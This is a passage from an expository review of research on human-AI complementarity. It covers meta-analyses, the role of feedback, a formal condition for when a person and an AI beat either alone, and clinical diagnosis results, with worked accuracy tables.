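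The results depended most on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI only has to beat her own unaided score, which she can do by accepting a few good suggestions. If the AI is better, she has to beat the AI's score, so she must accept nearly all its answers and reject only the wrong ones.

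Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. But the AI raised accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and only 9 on the birds, so people gained more from it on the task where they did worse with the AI than it did alone.

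In decision tasks, where people chose an option or gave a number, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they did better. There were only 34 results for creation tasks, so the true gain could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the difference arises because people can leave the routine parts of a creation task to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each do the whole job.

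Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and doing so did not always improve the results. In one, a model classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the model alone. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

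Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The meta-analysis recorded only whether people saw a confidence level, so it pooled informative levels with uninformative ones. Its result is therefore consistent with Li and Steyvers' finding that confidence helps when it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

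Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined all 74 studies and found that a typical one had a single session and no practice. The median number of cases was 30, and only ten studies told participants the right answers. The table shows *g* compared with the better party, with 95 percent intervals.

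| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only results where the AI gave explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The evidence that feedback matters in general is weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.4, meaning the data are about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. When the AI gave explanations, the factor was 21, which is usually considered strong evidence. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

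That conclusion is plausible but rests on few studies. Berger and colleagues list only four studies that gave both feedback and explanations, with 24 results between them. Both intervals for results with feedback include zero, so it is not clear that these pairs beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. More importantly, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more helpful AI, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features one at a time.

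Some direct evidence of learning supports their argument. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, which gave feedback on every case, provides similar evidence.

### A formal condition for complementarity

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (October 2026) worked out which pattern of right and wrong answers produces complementarity. They label each case with three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a case labeled 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept her answer.

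Suppose the final answer never changes when the person and the AI agree. Then they do better together than either does alone exactly when

Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100)

For the pair to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, the person must be right more often than wrong when she overrules the AI, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when she gives way to it. The final answer differs in accuracy from the AI's only when she overrules it, so the pair's accuracy minus the AI's is Pr(101) − Pr(010). It differs in accuracy from her own answer only when she gives way, so the pair's accuracy minus hers is Pr(011) − Pr(100).

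Here is one way for the pair in the earlier example to be right in 80 of 100 cases:

| Right at first | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the person | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |

She defers to the AI 20 times, which corrects 15 mistakes and introduces 5, so she scores 10 points higher than she would alone. But she also overrules the AI 15 times and is right in only 5 of those cases, so the pair scores 5 points lower than the AI would alone.

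If people sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on, Pr(101) − Pr(010) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) must each exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net loss from such changes. With or without this correction, the condition identifies which decisions have to go well, but not how someone could get better at them.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of medical diagnoses, five of which used a simulated AI. Clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

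| Diagnoses | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% |

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. Clinicians did better with the AI than alone in all seven. The gain was larger on heart recordings, where complementarity did not appear, than on colorectal lesions and ulcerative colitis, where it did.

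In the four failures, clinicians who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right. Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians mostly used the AI too little. When only the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 59 to 84 percent of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But when only the clinician was right, clinicians kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time, so the AI rarely led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

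Even a perfectly rational user may have reason to be cautious. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a user who knows that the AI's predictions have some connection with the truth, but not how good they are. They prove that she can use the AI in a way that guarantees an improvement over working alone if its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the opposite way. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgment poor enough, to make up for the overlap. They also found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction in forecasting and social science data. Asking a model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

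### Is beating the better party a fair test?

A tool can be worth having without complementarity. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI cannot be used alone, so the relevant measure is how much it improves the doctor's diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that comparing the person using AI with the person alone is appropriate in such cases.

Average accuracy can also hide the reason for involving a person. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the meta-analysis objected that people supervise AI mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 15 mistakes in 100 cases, and one of them does as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes. The total harm is 14 + 50 = 64. If a person working with the AI makes 20 ordinary mistakes, the total harm is only 20, although accuracy is lower. This is a good argument against relying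 on average accuracy, but it assumes that people catch the serious errors, which a researcher would have to test.

The pooled experiments also cover very different work, from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. Converting the results to *g* doesn't make them equally important. A 5-point improvement counts as 1.0 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and as 0.33 if the standard deviation is 15.

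The age of the AI was a more serious concern, because the 2024 analysis included little generative AI, such as chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost all new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The original pattern therefore appeared with generative AI too. But only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and because papers had to be peer-reviewed, many of the models are probably well behind those of late 2026. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' final check covered only 30 papers at each step.

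Better models will probably raise people's scores, but they may make complementarity harder to achieve. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that nobody can outperform a perfect AI, yet a person who accepts its answers is using a reliable process. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. If a person is right 30 percent of the time and an AI 35 percent, they would achieve complementarity by reaching 40 percent together, but their diagnoses would still be too unreliable for patients to trust.

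Ferrario and colleagues conclude that complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is evidence of reliability but needs support from other evidence. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives right results. If a doctor and an AI have repeatedly shown complementarity, a patient has some reason to trust their next diagnosis. The patient also needs to know whether someone tested the process under similar conditions, whether it works for people like them, and whether anyone monitors its mistakes. The size of the gain and the resources it requires matter too, since one extra point of accuracy may not justify doubling the time per case. The argument is persuasive, though it includes no formula for weighing these kinds of evidence. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing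 the Synergy Gap*, also want evaluations to go beyond accuracy, for instance by checking whether people keep their skills.

### The same average from different mistakes

The two meta-analyses are good evidence that accurate advice usually helps, though people tend to get less from a strong AI than they could. But the results vary widely. Among 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone in 140, or 44 percent. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the variation they report implies that about 95 percent of them lie between −2.4 and +1.9, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to the effect of a particular tool.

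An average also can't show why a particular pair falls short. In the earlier example of 100 cases, one user might accept the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, but also in all 10 cases where only she is right. Another might keep her own answer in all 10 of those cases but accept the AI's in only 10 of the 25. Both end up right in 80 cases, so a meta-analysis would record the same results for each: 70 percent for the user alone, 85 percent for the AI alone and 80 percent for the two together. But the first user needs help spotting the AI's mistakes, while the second needs a reason to take its advice more often.

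The debugging experiments that gave developers Tarantula's rankings would not have qualified for the 2024 analysis, because Tarantula can't repair a program and so has no score of its own to compare with a developer's. Nearly all the decision tasks in that analysis ended when the person chose an answer, whereas a developer who accepts the right file still has to fix the bug.
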